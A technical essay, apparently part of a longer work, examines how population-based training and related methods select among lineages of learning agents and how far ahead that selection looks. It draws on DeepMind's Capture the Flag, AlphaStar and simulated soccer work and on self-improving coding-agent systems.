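In these first experiments, the outer loop's score was mostly close to what the agents were already learning to increase. The Capture the Flag project deliberately separated the two. The goal of the game is to win, but the result arrives only after five minutes and thousands of actions, and an agent rewarded only for the result learned nothing. So Jaderberg and colleagues also rewarded agents during the match for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. The outer loop searched for how much each event should be worth. Each of the 30 agents began with its own randomly scaled table of these values, w.

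The inner loop trains an agent to maximise

J_inner = E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

where E stands for the average over matches, ρₜ for the game points at step t, and the sum runs from the start of the match to its end. The outer loop maximises

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

by changing w and the hyperparameters. The discount factor γ was fixed at 0.99. An agent takes 15 steps a second, so the weight of a reward halves with every 4.6 seconds of delay, and a reward one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. The outer loop applies no such discount within the match. A capture in the last minute counts as much towards winning as one in the first.

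The table of values connects the two. If agents that value picking up the flag tend to win, they leave more copies, and the population fills with agents whose inner loop trains them to pick it up. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both roughly doubled. Defence of the home base became more common at about the same time.

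For the copying step, the system periodically picked a rival for each agent and used Elo ratings from training matches to estimate which would win. In the preprint, the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%". Taken literally, this could make an agent with a 60 per cent chance copy a weaker rival. It probably means that an agent copied a rival that had at least a 70 per cent chance of beating it, which takes a lead of about 74 Elo points under the paper's rating formula.

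The estimate is for a match in which two copies of one agent play two copies of the other. The system never ran such matches and instead calculated the estimate by adding up the players' individual ratings. Every training match used four different members of the population. An agent therefore could not raise its score by playing especially well with an exact copy of itself, although two recent descendants of the same parent could end up on one team.

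An agent that copied a better one inherited its policy, reward values and hyperparameters. Each inherited value then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent up or down, except for the setting that governs the timescale of the agent's slower memory, which was redrawn from a fixed range. If the 5 per cent chance applied to each value separately, about half of all copies kept their parent's 13 reward values exactly. After a mutation, an agent had to play at least 1,000 matches before it could mutate again. That is 4.5 million steps, in the middle of the range used in 2017. Training lasted about 450,000 matches, so the agent in each of the population's 30 places could be replaced at most about 450 times.

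On maps that neither side had seen, pairs of the resulting agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than pairs of experienced human players. Two professional games testers, playing together and free to talk, learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map after studying the agents' usual routes for six hours. When the map changed with every match, the testers won only 25 per cent of the time.

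It is harder to say how much of this strength came from selection. One comparison used a version of the game without opponents, in which two agents fetch as many flags as they can. Agents trained by self-play with the game's standard points scored 9 flags a match, while agents trained in a population with PBT and the same points scored 14. When PBT could also change the reward values, the score rose to 23, and a more elaborate network with two timescales raised it to 37. The rise from 9 to 14 combines the effects of two changes, since population training gave agents more varied partners and opponents and added an outer loop that copied the best agents. The rise from 14 to 23 is better evidence for selection, because the main difference was that the outer loop could also adjust the rewards the agents learned from.

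### Three conditions for selection among lineages

DeepMind had tried PBT on StarCraft II before AlphaStar. The 2017 experiments included six mini-games, such as collecting minerals or defeating a small group of enemies, with 30 agents whose learning rates evolved. PBT improved the average result only slightly, from 36 to 39 per cent of human performance. Several of the researchers, including Vinyals, went on to build AlphaStar.

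PBT meets the three conditions that biologists commonly give for natural selection. The first is variation, meaning that agents differ in ways that affect how well they do, and PBT agents start with different settings and weights. The second is inheritance, meaning that new agents resemble the ones they come from, and in PBT a copy takes over both the settings and the weights. The third is that more successful agents leave more copies, and PBT's copying rule favours agents with high scores.

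The last condition is easy to overlook, because any system that copies agents produces family trees. If four agents, A, B, C and D, each leave one copy that carries on training, the lineages diverge and may improve enormously, but each still makes up a quarter of the population, so nothing has been selected. If A and B instead leave two copies each and C and D leave none, half the lineages disappear, along with any habits found only in them. Even then, selection favours the habits of A and B only if those agents were copied because they succeeded.

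### The January 2019 league

The first public AlphaStar clearly met the first two conditions. According to DeepMind, new competitors joined the league by branching from existing ones, whose original versions were frozen. A branch therefore began with what its parent had learned. Competitors were also given different objectives. One might have to beat a single rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals while building more of a particular unit. Objectives, hyperparameters and the choice of opponents could change at each iteration, which resembles PBT's mutation step.

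DeepMind does not state which competitors were branched. The league selected lineages much as PBT does if the strongest competitors had more branches, but not if every competitor had one branch or if the researchers spread the branches to keep the league diverse. DeepMind describes the method as taking "the ideas of population-based and multi-agent reinforcement learning further", which fits either possibility.

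The changes in how the agents played do not show whether selection shaped the league. Early in the 14 days of training, agents in the league favoured risky early attacks with cannons or invisible units, and later they switched to strategies with a stronger economy. Selection could have produced this shift by branching more often from agents with strong economies, but so could gradient learning, if each agent gave up the early attack once its opponents had learned to stop it.

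DeepMind did select agents by success for its matches against professionals. It drew them from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of competitors that is hardest for any opponent to exploit. The agents played two professionals, with about another week of training between the two. This selection can favour whatever traits the chosen agents have. But DeepMind does not say that more new competitors were branched from those agents, and without that, the selection could not build up a trait over many rounds as repeated copying can.

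### The October 2019 league

Vinyals and colleagues call the January system a different and preliminary version. According to DeepMind's October account, the later league started only from agents trained on human matches and took none from earlier experiments, so it did not continue the January lineages. The league's twelve learners varied widely in race, role and opponents. Each main agent kept building on its own weights for 44 days, which is a simple form of inheritance. The published method has no step in which a successful learner's weights replace those of a less successful one.

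Few agents in the league could usefully have copied each other's weights. Each race had its own supervised network and only one main agent. To copy a better main agent, the Terran main agent would have had to take the weights of a Protoss or Zerg player, losing most of its learned Terran skill. Only the league exploiters came in pairs of the same race, and the paper describes no copying between them either.

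Resets remove learned weights, but they work in almost the opposite direction to PBT. A main exploiter that reliably beats the main agents is reset to the supervised weights immediately, while one that keeps failing trains until its time runs out, so success ends its line of learning sooner. A league exploiter's reset is random, and equally likely whether it beat the whole league or ran out of time.

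A successful exploiter leaves a frozen copy, and the matchmaking rule gives that copy more matches for as long as the main agents have trouble with it. This is a kind of selection by success, but the copy does not learn from those matches, and no new learner starts from its weights. It can have a lasting effect only through the other agents that train against it.

In DI-engine's open-source version of the league, the function that resets an exploiter only returns the location of the supervised weights, although its name, "mutate", suggests an evolving population. This is not DeepMind's code, but it follows the published rules closely.

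David Choi, one of the paper's lead authors, worked on AlphaStar's multi-agent algorithms and wrote a master's thesis about the system, *AlphaStar: Considerations and Human-like Constraints for Deep Learning Game Interfaces* (2020). His account of the league's origins does not mention evolution. He connects AlphaStar with the Capture the Flag project because both train a population of agents that compete with one another. In theoretical terms, he describes league training as an extension of Policy Space Response Oracles, a method that repeatedly trains a new strategy to beat a mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the collection, keeping the old strategies available as opponents. Vinyals and colleagues also list the Capture the Flag agents as related work. They name population-based training as that project's method and describe their own as a league with exploiters.

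The October league therefore trained a population and kept a detailed record of its past, but as published it did not select lineages. Carlsmith's imagined StarCraft population, in which designers keep the best of 1,000 agents, is closer to PBT than to AlphaStar. A league can include selection, however. In Tencent's TStarBot-X, the evolutionary exploiters restarted from their most successful predecessors. They differed from one another, inherited learned weights, and left successors according to their success, so that part of the league met all three conditions. The exploitative exploiters of Huang and colleagues restart from the latest main agent, so they also inherit learned weights, but they always copy the same role, whether or not it is doing well.

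The three DeepMind systems compare as follows:

| | Capture the Flag | AlphaStar, January 2019 | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new or restarted learner inherits | A better agent's weights, reward values and hyperparameters, some of them altered | An existing competitor's weights, with an objective and hyperparameters that may change | The supervised weights, with nothing learned in the league |
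| What the system removes | The weaker agent's weights, reward values and hyperparameters | Nothing that DeepMind describes; the originals stay on as frozen players | An exploiter's current weights, though a frozen copy stays in the league |
| Score that decides | Estimated chance of beating another agent | Not stated for branching | None for copying; a 70 per cent win rate or a time limit triggers freezing and possible resets |
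| Selection among lineages | Yes | Possible, but not established | None in the published method |

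## How far ahead does selection among lineages look?

The discount factor determines how much weight a single agent's learning gives to later rewards. The outer loop of population-based training (PBT) does not add up scores over many rounds of selection in the same way, with a little less weight on each later round. If it did, a trait that lowered a lineage's score now would spread whenever the later gain was large enough.

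At each round, the copying step replaces the agents that are doing badly at that moment, rather than adding up scores across rounds. A lineage with no members left can't benefit from a later gain, however large. Selection can therefore favor a trait with a delayed benefit only if the lineage survives until that benefit appears.

### Lineages grow by multiplication

If every member of a lineage leaves two agents at a round, itself and one copy, the lineage doubles. If the same happens at the next round, it has quadrupled. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the general formula. Harris's subject is AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. That amount is the program's fitness. Starting from one program, the size of its lineage after s generations is

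Z(s) = f₀ × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₛ₋₁

where f₀ is the first program's fitness and each later f is the average fitness of its descendants in that generation.

A lineage's growth over several generations is the product of its fitness in each one. Fitnesses of 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2 have a higher sum than five 1s, but their product is zero, so the lineage dies out, while five 1s keep it at its original size. Fluctuations reduce growth even without a zero. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 averages 1 but shrinks by a quarter every two generations. The formula has no discount factor, so doubling in the fortieth generation multiplies the lineage by as much as doubling in the first.

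For the long run, Harris defines the lineage exponent:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the geometric mean of its average fitness over the generations, or the constant fitness that would produce the same growth. For the alternating lineage it is about 0.87. Harris proved that a lineage takes over if its exponent is higher than the rest of the population's. A branch with a lower exponent may have many descendants for a while, but its share eventually falls towards zero. In this idealised setting, a program's first few scores matter much less than how fit its descendants are later.

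Average fitness does not have to rise either. Harris's simplest counterexample is a single line in which each program designs one successor worse than itself, so there is never a better program to select. Harris also points out that a weaker descendant may be a necessary step towards a much stronger one.

Another case, from biology, is the survival of the flattest. Organisms on a tall, narrow fitness peak lose most of their offspring to harmful mutations, so a population on a lower but broader peak can outgrow them. PBT might favour the same kind of robustness. It alters a copy's hyperparameters by about 20 per cent, and in the published Atari family tree some agents scored far below their parents. An agent whose skill survives such changes could found a larger lineage than a slightly better agent whose copies often fail. Such robustness would help a lineage across rounds without raising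 the current score, though this is an inference from the model.

Harris did find conditions under which fitness climbs to the highest level the programs can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which goes on copying itself unchanged. Locked copies preserve a lineage's gains while its other members keep changing. A PBT population has no equivalent of these copies, because all its agents keep training.

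### What small populations and truncation change

Harris's model tracks shares of an unlimited population. The share of a lineage with a fitness of 0.5 halves each generation but never quite reaches zero, so the lineage can recover later. A PBT population, by contrast, has perhaps 30 or 80 places, and an agent either keeps its place or loses it.

The model also assigns each program a fixed fitness, but under PBT's truncation rule, in which the bottom fifth of the population copies from the top fifth, fitness depends on rank. The same agent can have a fitness of 2 among weak rivals and 0 among strong ones. And because the population has a fixed size, a lineage stops growing once it fills the population. In the limit, the exponent is 1 for that lineage and 0 for every other, which does not measure how close the contest was. The relevant outcome in PBT is which lineages survive the limited number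 of rounds in a training run.

Suppose a new habit lowers an agent's score by 5 points in each of two selection intervals, then raises it by 15 points in each of the next two, for a net gain of 20 points. The habit passes to any copies, and without it the agent would always score at the population's median. Whether the habit spreads depends on how far apart the other agents' scores are.

Take two populations whose scores follow a bell curve. In the bunched population, the standard deviation is 4 points, so the bottom fifth begins about 3.4 points below the median. In the spread-out population, the standard deviation is 10 points and the bottom fifth begins about 8.4 points below. The lineage's expected size after each round is then:

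| Round | Score relative to the median | Lineage size, bunched population | Lineage size, spread-out population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | +15 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | +15 | 0 | 4 |

In the bunched population, the first loss puts the agent in the bottom fifth, and a copy of another agent replaces it. In the spread-out population, the same loss leaves the agent in the middle, so it keeps its place. Its lineage then doubles twice when the gain arrives, whereas the lineage of an agent without the habit would have had one member throughout.

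No discount factor reproduces both outcomes. If γ applies to each selection interval, the discounted sum of the four changes is

−5 − 5γ + 15γ² + 15γ³

which is positive for any γ above about 0.58. A process that maximised this sum would accept the habit in both populations or reject it in both. The sizes of the gains and losses also count differently. With any γ above zero, a large enough later gain outweighs an early loss, but in the bunched population even a gain of a million points would come too late. In the spread-out population, a gain of 15 points earns no more copies than a gain of 1,500, since both put the agent in the top fifth.

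How much a sacrifice affects a lineage also depends on the agent's rank beforehand. A small loss in performance has no effect if the agent is in the middle of the population. But an agent that would otherwise be in the top fifth misses out on a copy if it slips into the middle, and two such rounds leave its lineage at a quarter of the size it would have had.

A lineage is most likely to die out while it is small, and a new trait normally starts in one agent. If 80 agents reach the copying step together, the rule replaces 16 of them, so a lineage with 17 members cannot vanish in a single round. Its members will also have diverged during training, so the trait may not lower their performance at the same time. If half of a large lineage is in the top fifth and the other half is in the bottom fifth, its average fitness is 1 and its size holds steady.

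### A softer rule brings back the sum

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of PBT, describes a version that, unlike truncation, chooses parents without a sharp cut-off. At each round, each agent has a fixed chance of being replaced. The replacement is a copy of agent j with probability proportional to exp(Fⱼ), where Fⱼ is agent j's score.

If the system redraws every agent at every round, an agent's expected number of copies is proportional to exp(F). Over several rounds these factors multiply, and

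exp(F₁) × exp(F₂) × exp(F₃) = exp(F₁ + F₂ + F₃)

The expected size of a lineage therefore depends on the undiscounted sum of its scores. If one unit of F equals 10 points, the habit that changes a lineage's scores by −5, −5, +15 and +15 multiplies the lineage's expected size by exp(2), or about 7.4, compared with a lineage that always scores at the median.

That is an average, and results in a small population can differ greatly from it. An agent 5 points below the median leaves an average of 0.6 copies per round, if the average agent leaves 1. In a population of about 80, such a line dies out by chance within two rounds about three times in four, before its gains arrive. A line that makes no sacrifice dies out within two rounds about half the time. The expected gain comes from the minority of cases in which the line survives and grows large. Redrawing only some of the agents each round makes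 early loss less likely but slows the response to scores.

On average, the soft rule favours patient lineages, although random draws often eliminate them anyway. Truncation is harsher than the soft rule on agents in the bottom fifth, but every other agent is certain to keep its place.

### The learning-rate problem

Jaderberg and colleagues, who designed PBT, knew that it favoured quick gains and called it "inherently greedy" in the 2017 paper. The clearest evidence that this greediness does harm comes from *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021), a study of how PBT sets the learning rate.

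A high learning rate lets a network keep making large changes, which helps over a long run but prevents it from settling on the best nearby solution. Lowering the rate usually improves accuracy at once. Good hand-designed schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of training and lower it afterwards. In PBT, an agent that lowers its rate early improves before its rivals, which then copy that agent.

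Dalibard and Jaderberg showed this with a network that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training images. They ran PBT with 50 agents, and the bottom quarter copied from the top quarter every 2,400 training steps, or about two passes through the images. The standard hand-made schedule first cuts the learning rate after 30 passes. To follow it, a lineage would have had to survive about 15 rounds of selection against rivals that improved quickly by cutting the rate earlier.

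PBT instead lowered the rate from the beginning. To compare their scores with earlier published results, the researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each using the sequence of learning rates behind one run's best network. These networks classified 71.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 76.6 per cent for the hand-made schedule. The schedule PBT found was therefore at fault, even though the selected lineages had won every comparison along the way.

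Greedy selection does not always do this much harm. In the 2017 machine-translation experiment, PBT still raised the learning rate before lowering it, and it beat a heavily tuned baseline. A schedule that is good in the long run can survive selection if its early stages are also competitive, which was not the case on ImageNet.

### Scoring the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, Faster Improvement Rate PBT (FIRE PBT), changes the selection criterion for some agents. It assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

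The system splits its agents into several sub-populations that each run ordinary PBT internally. The first scores agents by current accuracy, so it quickly moves to low learning rates. The others score agents by how well their weights respond to further training with the settings of the next sub-population down the chain. So an agent with a high learning rate can survive despite poor accuracy, as long as its weights are a good starting point for a network with a lower rate.

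Separate workers called evaluators measure this. An evaluator copies one agent's weights, takes the hyperparameters of the best agent in the next sub-population, and continues training while recording its accuracy. Because a weak network often improves faster than a strong one, the system lines up the resulting curves at the same level of accuracy before comparing them.

Suppose one evaluator starts at 60 per cent accuracy and another at 64. The comparison begins when the first reaches 64, and both then get the same number of training steps. If the first reaches 70 per cent and the second 68, the first evaluator's agent gains two points and the second's loses two. An agent's score is its total over all such comparisons.

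The evaluators also pass weights between the sub-populations. When an evaluator is improving faster than the agent whose settings it borrowed, and the difference is statistically significant, that agent copies the evaluator's weights. The best networks therefore pass through all the sub-populations, from high learning rates to low ones.

On ImageNet, FIRE PBT with 50 workers found schedules that reached 76.5 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the hand-made schedule. With only 22 workers it still reached 76.0 per cent, well above ordinary PBT with 50, so the improvement did not depend on a larger population. Dalibard and Jaderberg also tested both methods on Ant and Humanoid, two simulated bodies that learn to walk. FIRE PBT learned faster and scored higher than PBT or random search, though each method had only three runs.

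The new score rewards delayed benefits, but only if they appear within a limited time. The system stops an evaluator, which is a trial descendant, if it shows no sign of catching up. In the ImageNet experiment, an evaluator that never reached its target's range of accuracy stopped after about 7,200 steps, or three selection intervals. Selection would still not reward a benefit that took much longer to appear. The method also depends on its assumption about rates of improvement, which is reasonable for learning rates but could fail for a skill that shows no benefit for a long time and then improves suddenly.

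### Scoring an agent by its descendants

A more direct approach is to wait and see how an agent's descendants perform. Researchers have tried this with self-improving coding agents. Each agent is a program built around a language model and can edit its own code to produce a new version. The language model's weights stay fixed, so descendants inherit only the surrounding program.

An early system of this kind, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), starts with one coding agent and keeps every version it produces in an archive. An agent from the archive edits its own code, and the system tests the resulting child on programming tasks. A low-scoring agent stays in the archive and can still become a parent much later, which removes the survival threshold that makes PBT favor short-term gains.

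The system still has to choose which agents to develop, however, and it favours those with high scores of their own. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this misses agents that are mediocre at the tasks but good ancestors. They borrow the word "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley for an agent together with all its descendants, which is the same thing as a lineage here. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search:

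CMP(a) = E[highest final score among a and its descendants]

This measure ignores intermediate scores, so its horizon is the rest of the search. An agent's descendants could spend many generations getting better at editing code without improving on the benchmark, and the agent would lose nothing as long as one of them eventually did well. Wang and colleagues proved that a system that knew the true CMP could imitate the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove the change is worthwhile. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

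The true CMP depends on the future, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from descendants that already exist:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A has passed 4 tasks out of 10, and its three descendants have passed 6, 7 and 7 out of 10. Pooling these results gives A an estimate of 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. Agent B has passed 5 out of 10, but its two descendants have passed only 4 and 3, so its estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. A looks like the better parent, even though B's own score is higher. The system draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade, with more variation where there are fewer results, and develops the agent with the highest draw rather than the highest estimate.

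Wang and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing it with the performance of each agent's best descendant. They left out the agent's own results and those of the branch containing the best descendant, since including them would have inflated the correlation. On SWE-Verified-60, a set of 60 programming tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the score that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the one that guided a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the gap is much smaller, with correlations of 0.51 for the clade estimate, 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's score and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the clade estimate had a much higher correlation than the other two scores under either weighting.

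The effect on the final agents was more modest:

| | SWE-Verified-60 | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more of the 60 tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine and used less than half as much processor time on this benchmark. But the two systems differ in more than clade scoring. For example, the Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop testing an unpromising agent after a few failures, and it tests and develops several agents at once. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole design than for clade scoring alone.

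Estimates based on descendants also depend on how the search distributes its effort, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems. An agent that the search has never developed has no descendants, so its own results are the only evidence about it, and they may not show its promise. Descendant-based estimates can capture later benefits that a score for the agent alone would miss, but only once some descendant has begun to show them.

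A fairer test gives each candidate ancestor the same number of attempts to produce a good successor. Liu and colleagues describe one such test of AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent and keeps the versions that do better research. When its developers used one of the resulting agents to improve other agents, it did about as well as the original improver, scoring about 0.780 against 0.782 over three runs each. The experiment is small, but it gives no sign that selecting agents for their own performance had made them better ancestors.

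*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses information about descendants in nearly the opposite way. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the code that designs its successors. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its own performance and falls with the number of working children it already has, whatever their scores. This spreads effort over more lineages instead of rewarding the most successful ones. Versions without this open-ended exploration made little or no progress. The agents are also told how many rounds are left and can propose changes meant to help many generations later. Any such foresight comes from the language model that writes the changes, while selection only compares the results.

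### When a good child keeps a weak parent ahead

Crediting ancestors for their descendants' performance can also go wrong. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for better programs and revises its own search rules as it goes. In one task, ConvDiv, it had to write faster code for a calculation on graphics chips. At one stage, the agent ranked each candidate program by its own speed or its best child's, whichever was higher.

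Under this rule, a program 1.13 times as fast as the original code continued to rank above one that was 2.85 times as fast, because the slower program had produced a very good child. The slower program's new children included the two worst results of that round. The agent then cut the weight of a candidate's children to 5 per cent.

The mistake was to treat a parent's past success as a prediction of its future success. Once an excellent child exists, the search can develop that child directly, so the parent is worth returning to only if it is likely to produce more children as good. A single excellent child is weak evidence of that, since it may have been lucky. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate is less vulnerable to luck because it pools results from the entire clade, so a lineage with one success and many failures gets a low score.

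Other runs of the same system show the danger of ignoring descendants. In a puzzle about sorting stacks of boxes, the search kept only its highest-scoring programs. The agent later found that every large gain from a redesign had come from a compact parent, smaller than about 27 kilobytes, and that the survival rule had eliminated such programs. The agent then changed the rule to protect the best compact program. In a database task, the search had long since dropped a program that had produced only one child, even though all the leading candidates descended from that child.

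These programs had modest scores but unusual potential, a combination that selection on current scores handles worst. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task, with many changes happening at once, so they do not claim to measure the effect of any single revision. Even so, in these runs a strict survival threshold removed useful ancestors, and generous credit for children led selection to keep favouring a poor one.

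### How score, interval and threshold combine

In PBT, the horizon depends on the selection interval, which part of that interval the score covers, and how far an agent can fall behind before it is replaced. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) observes that earlier methods of this kind fixed the interval without discussing the choice.

The habit that costs 5 points for two intervals and then gains 15 points for two shows how these interact. Suppose the designers stop comparing agents after each interval and compare them only once, at the end of all four. The score could be an average over the whole period. It could also cover only the last ten episodes, as in the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments. With the same two populations as before, the lineage's expected final size is:

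| When and how the system scores agents | Bunched population | Spread-out population |
|---|---|---|
| After each of the four intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Once, on the average of all four | 2 | 1 |
| Once, on the last ten episodes | 2 | 2 |

In the bunched population, waiting lets the habit survive, because its average effect of +5 is enough to reach the top fifth and the early loss no longer leads to elimination. In the spread-out population, the early loss was already harmless, and waiting makes the lineage smaller because a single comparison gives it fewer chances to multiply. An average of +5 isn't enough to reach the top fifth there, so the habit brings no extra copies. A score based on the last ten episodes ignores the early loss, which makes it the most favourable to an investment that pays off just before the comparison.

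Capture the Flag had a different kind of threshold, since an agent copied a rival only if the rival led it by about 74 rating points. An agent with a habit that lowered its rating by 50 points could therefore be replaced or kept depending on which rival the system happened to draw. It would be replaced if the rival had already been 30 points ahead, but not if the two had been equal.

Longer intervals also mean fewer rounds of selection in a training run. The Atari agents of 2017 went through 250 rounds at the shortest interval and 25 at the longest. A designer who lengthens the interval to protect traits whose benefits take longer to appear also gives those traits fewer rounds in which to spread.

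## Does selection make agents plan further ahead within an episode?

The discount factor is a hyperparameter like the learning rate, so an outer loop can mutate it and copy it along with the other hyperparameters. Selection then acts directly on how far into the future rewards count in each agent's learning.

With a discount factor g, a reward k steps away has a weight of g to the power of k. Over an endless run of steps, these weights add up to

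1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

As a rule of thumb, a learner therefore looks about 1/(1 − g) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for g = 0.99 and 1,000 for g = 0.999. This limit is soft, since a reward at that distance still counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. When g is near 1, small changes in it greatly affect the horizon. Raising g from 0.99 to 0.999, an increase of less than 1 per cent, makes the horizon ten times as long.

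### Two-a-side soccer

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) reports the fullest experiment on evolved discount factors. In it, 32 agents learned to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator. Players choose an action every 0.05 seconds, and a match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds (900 steps).

Agents earn a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding. Random play seldom produces a goal, so in most versions the researchers added two rewards that arrive continually, one for running towards the ball and one for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Neither requires any cooperation. The outer loop adjusts the weight α of each reward and, in the most elaborate versions, gives each its own discount factor γ. The inner loop then maximises

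J = E[Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ,ₜ]

where rⱼ,ₜ is the reward of type j at step t.

Selection depends only on match results. Each match uses four agents drawn at random, and the result changes their Elo ratings. When an agent comes up for comparison, the system picks a rival at random, and the agent copies it if its own expected win rate against that rival is below 47 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 rating points. A win over an equally rated team moves a rating by 0.05 points, so a gap of that size reflects hundreds of matches. Agents train for 2 billion steps before their first comparison and another 400 million before each later one. An agent that copies a rival takes all of its weights but only about half of its hyperparameters, chosen at random. Each hyperparameter then has a one in ten chance of mutating by 20 per cent, within bounds that keep the discount factor valid.

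The population's discount factor rose during training. When each reward had its own discount factor, the horizon lengthened for goals scored, goals conceded and the ball's speed towards goal, but quickly shortened for running towards the ball once the agents had learned to move. Selection therefore favoured a long horizon for rewards closely tied to winning and a short one for a reward that mainly helps beginners, rather than long horizons in general.

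At first the agents all ran straight at the ball, and teammates crowded round it. Later they chased it less and spread out more. The overall frequency of passes stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.

Liu and colleagues also tested one agent in a fixed scene, with the ball at its feet, two opponents in front and a teammate on the left or right. They ran 100 trials for each side and counted passes in the first five seconds. After 5 billion training steps, the agent completed none with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56, and interceptions had fallen from 90 or more to under 30.

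A follow-up, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), used humanoid players with 56 controllable joint movements. The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, and to dribble and shoot in drills. A population of 16 then played full matches, with the outer loop again setting a weight and a discount factor for each reward. For roughly the first 24 hours of training, the players chased the ball individually, then they began to divide the work. By the end, exactly one of the two teammates was within two metres of the ball more than 85 per cent of the time.

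Liu and colleagues also added two rewards for coordination, one for kicking towards a teammate and one for covering more of the pitch, but the resulting teams were generally weaker. The researchers suggest that the outer loop did not tune the extra hyperparameters well, perhaps because 16 agents were too few to search so many settings.

### Why greedy selection can favour a longer horizon

PBT can make agents more patient within a match even though it favours quick gains, because the delay between a pass and a goal is only seconds and the system compares agents after many matches. An agent that gives up the ball now to score later in the match has already benefited by the time its rating counts, so its lineage does not have to survive a bad round of selection first.

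As in Capture the Flag, the outer loop applies no discount within a match, so a late goal counts as much as an early one. Raising the agent's discount factor, g, therefore brings its learned behavior closer to what the outer loop selects for.

Distant rewards are harder to learn from because many other events affect them, so a very high discount factor is not necessarily best from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that, for an agent trained to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it ran, higher discount factors covered more of the task but made learning less stable. An agent new to soccer may therefore do best with a short horizon and benefit from a longer one only after it can control the ball, which would explain the gradual rise in the discount factor.

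Greedy selection could also block such a rise if a higher discount factor took several selection intervals to improve performance. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* shows how much greedy selection can hurt performance when tuning other settings. On Walker2D, a simulated walking task, ordinary PBT compared agents every million steps and tuned their learning rates and how strongly training encouraged varied actions. Its score rose only from 3,822 after 50 million steps to 3,870 after a billion, while the score of random search, which copied nothing, rose from 3,309 to 7,005. The experiment did not tune the discount factor, but the same copying rule would apply to it.

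### Did the longer horizon cause the teamwork?

In the soccer experiments, the discount factor rose and teamwork appeared, but the results don't establish that one caused the other. The reward weights changed during the same period. The reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance, which could have ended the ball chasing by itself. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank almost to nothing, then grew again late in training as the agents learned to defend. Opponents were also improving, and every agent had more practice.

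Causation could also run the other way, with teamwork making a long horizon useful. A long horizon helps a player little if its teammate never receives a pass, because distant results are then mostly noise. Once teammates can work together, later goals become easier to predict, and a higher discount factor may start to help.

The natural test would keep the discount factor fixed while the other hyperparameters evolved, but none of the versions that Liu and colleagues compared did this. The closest comparison added separate discount factors and separate predictions for each reward. The version with these additions took 15 billion steps to reach a level of play that the version without them reached in 35 billion. It was ultimately weaker against the fixed test opponents but had the highest rating in a tournament among the trained teams. These results are mixed support for the combined change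 and weak evidence about the discount factors alone.

It is also unclear how strongly selection acted on the discount factor. The researchers repeated one experiment with three random starting points, reasoning that a hyperparameter that matters should evolve similarly each time. They name the learning rate of the value-predicting network and the push towards varied actions as settings that did so, but not the discount factor. An agent copied for its good weights can pass on a discount factor that didn't help it, and copying only half of the hyperparameters reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

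The Capture the Flag agents learned to follow teammates and defend their base even though Jaderberg and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.99, a look-ahead of only about seven seconds. Teamwork therefore does not require a rising discount factor. The outer loop could make up for the short horizon by adjusting the rewards for steps towards a capture, such as picking up the flag.

### Memory and slower timescales

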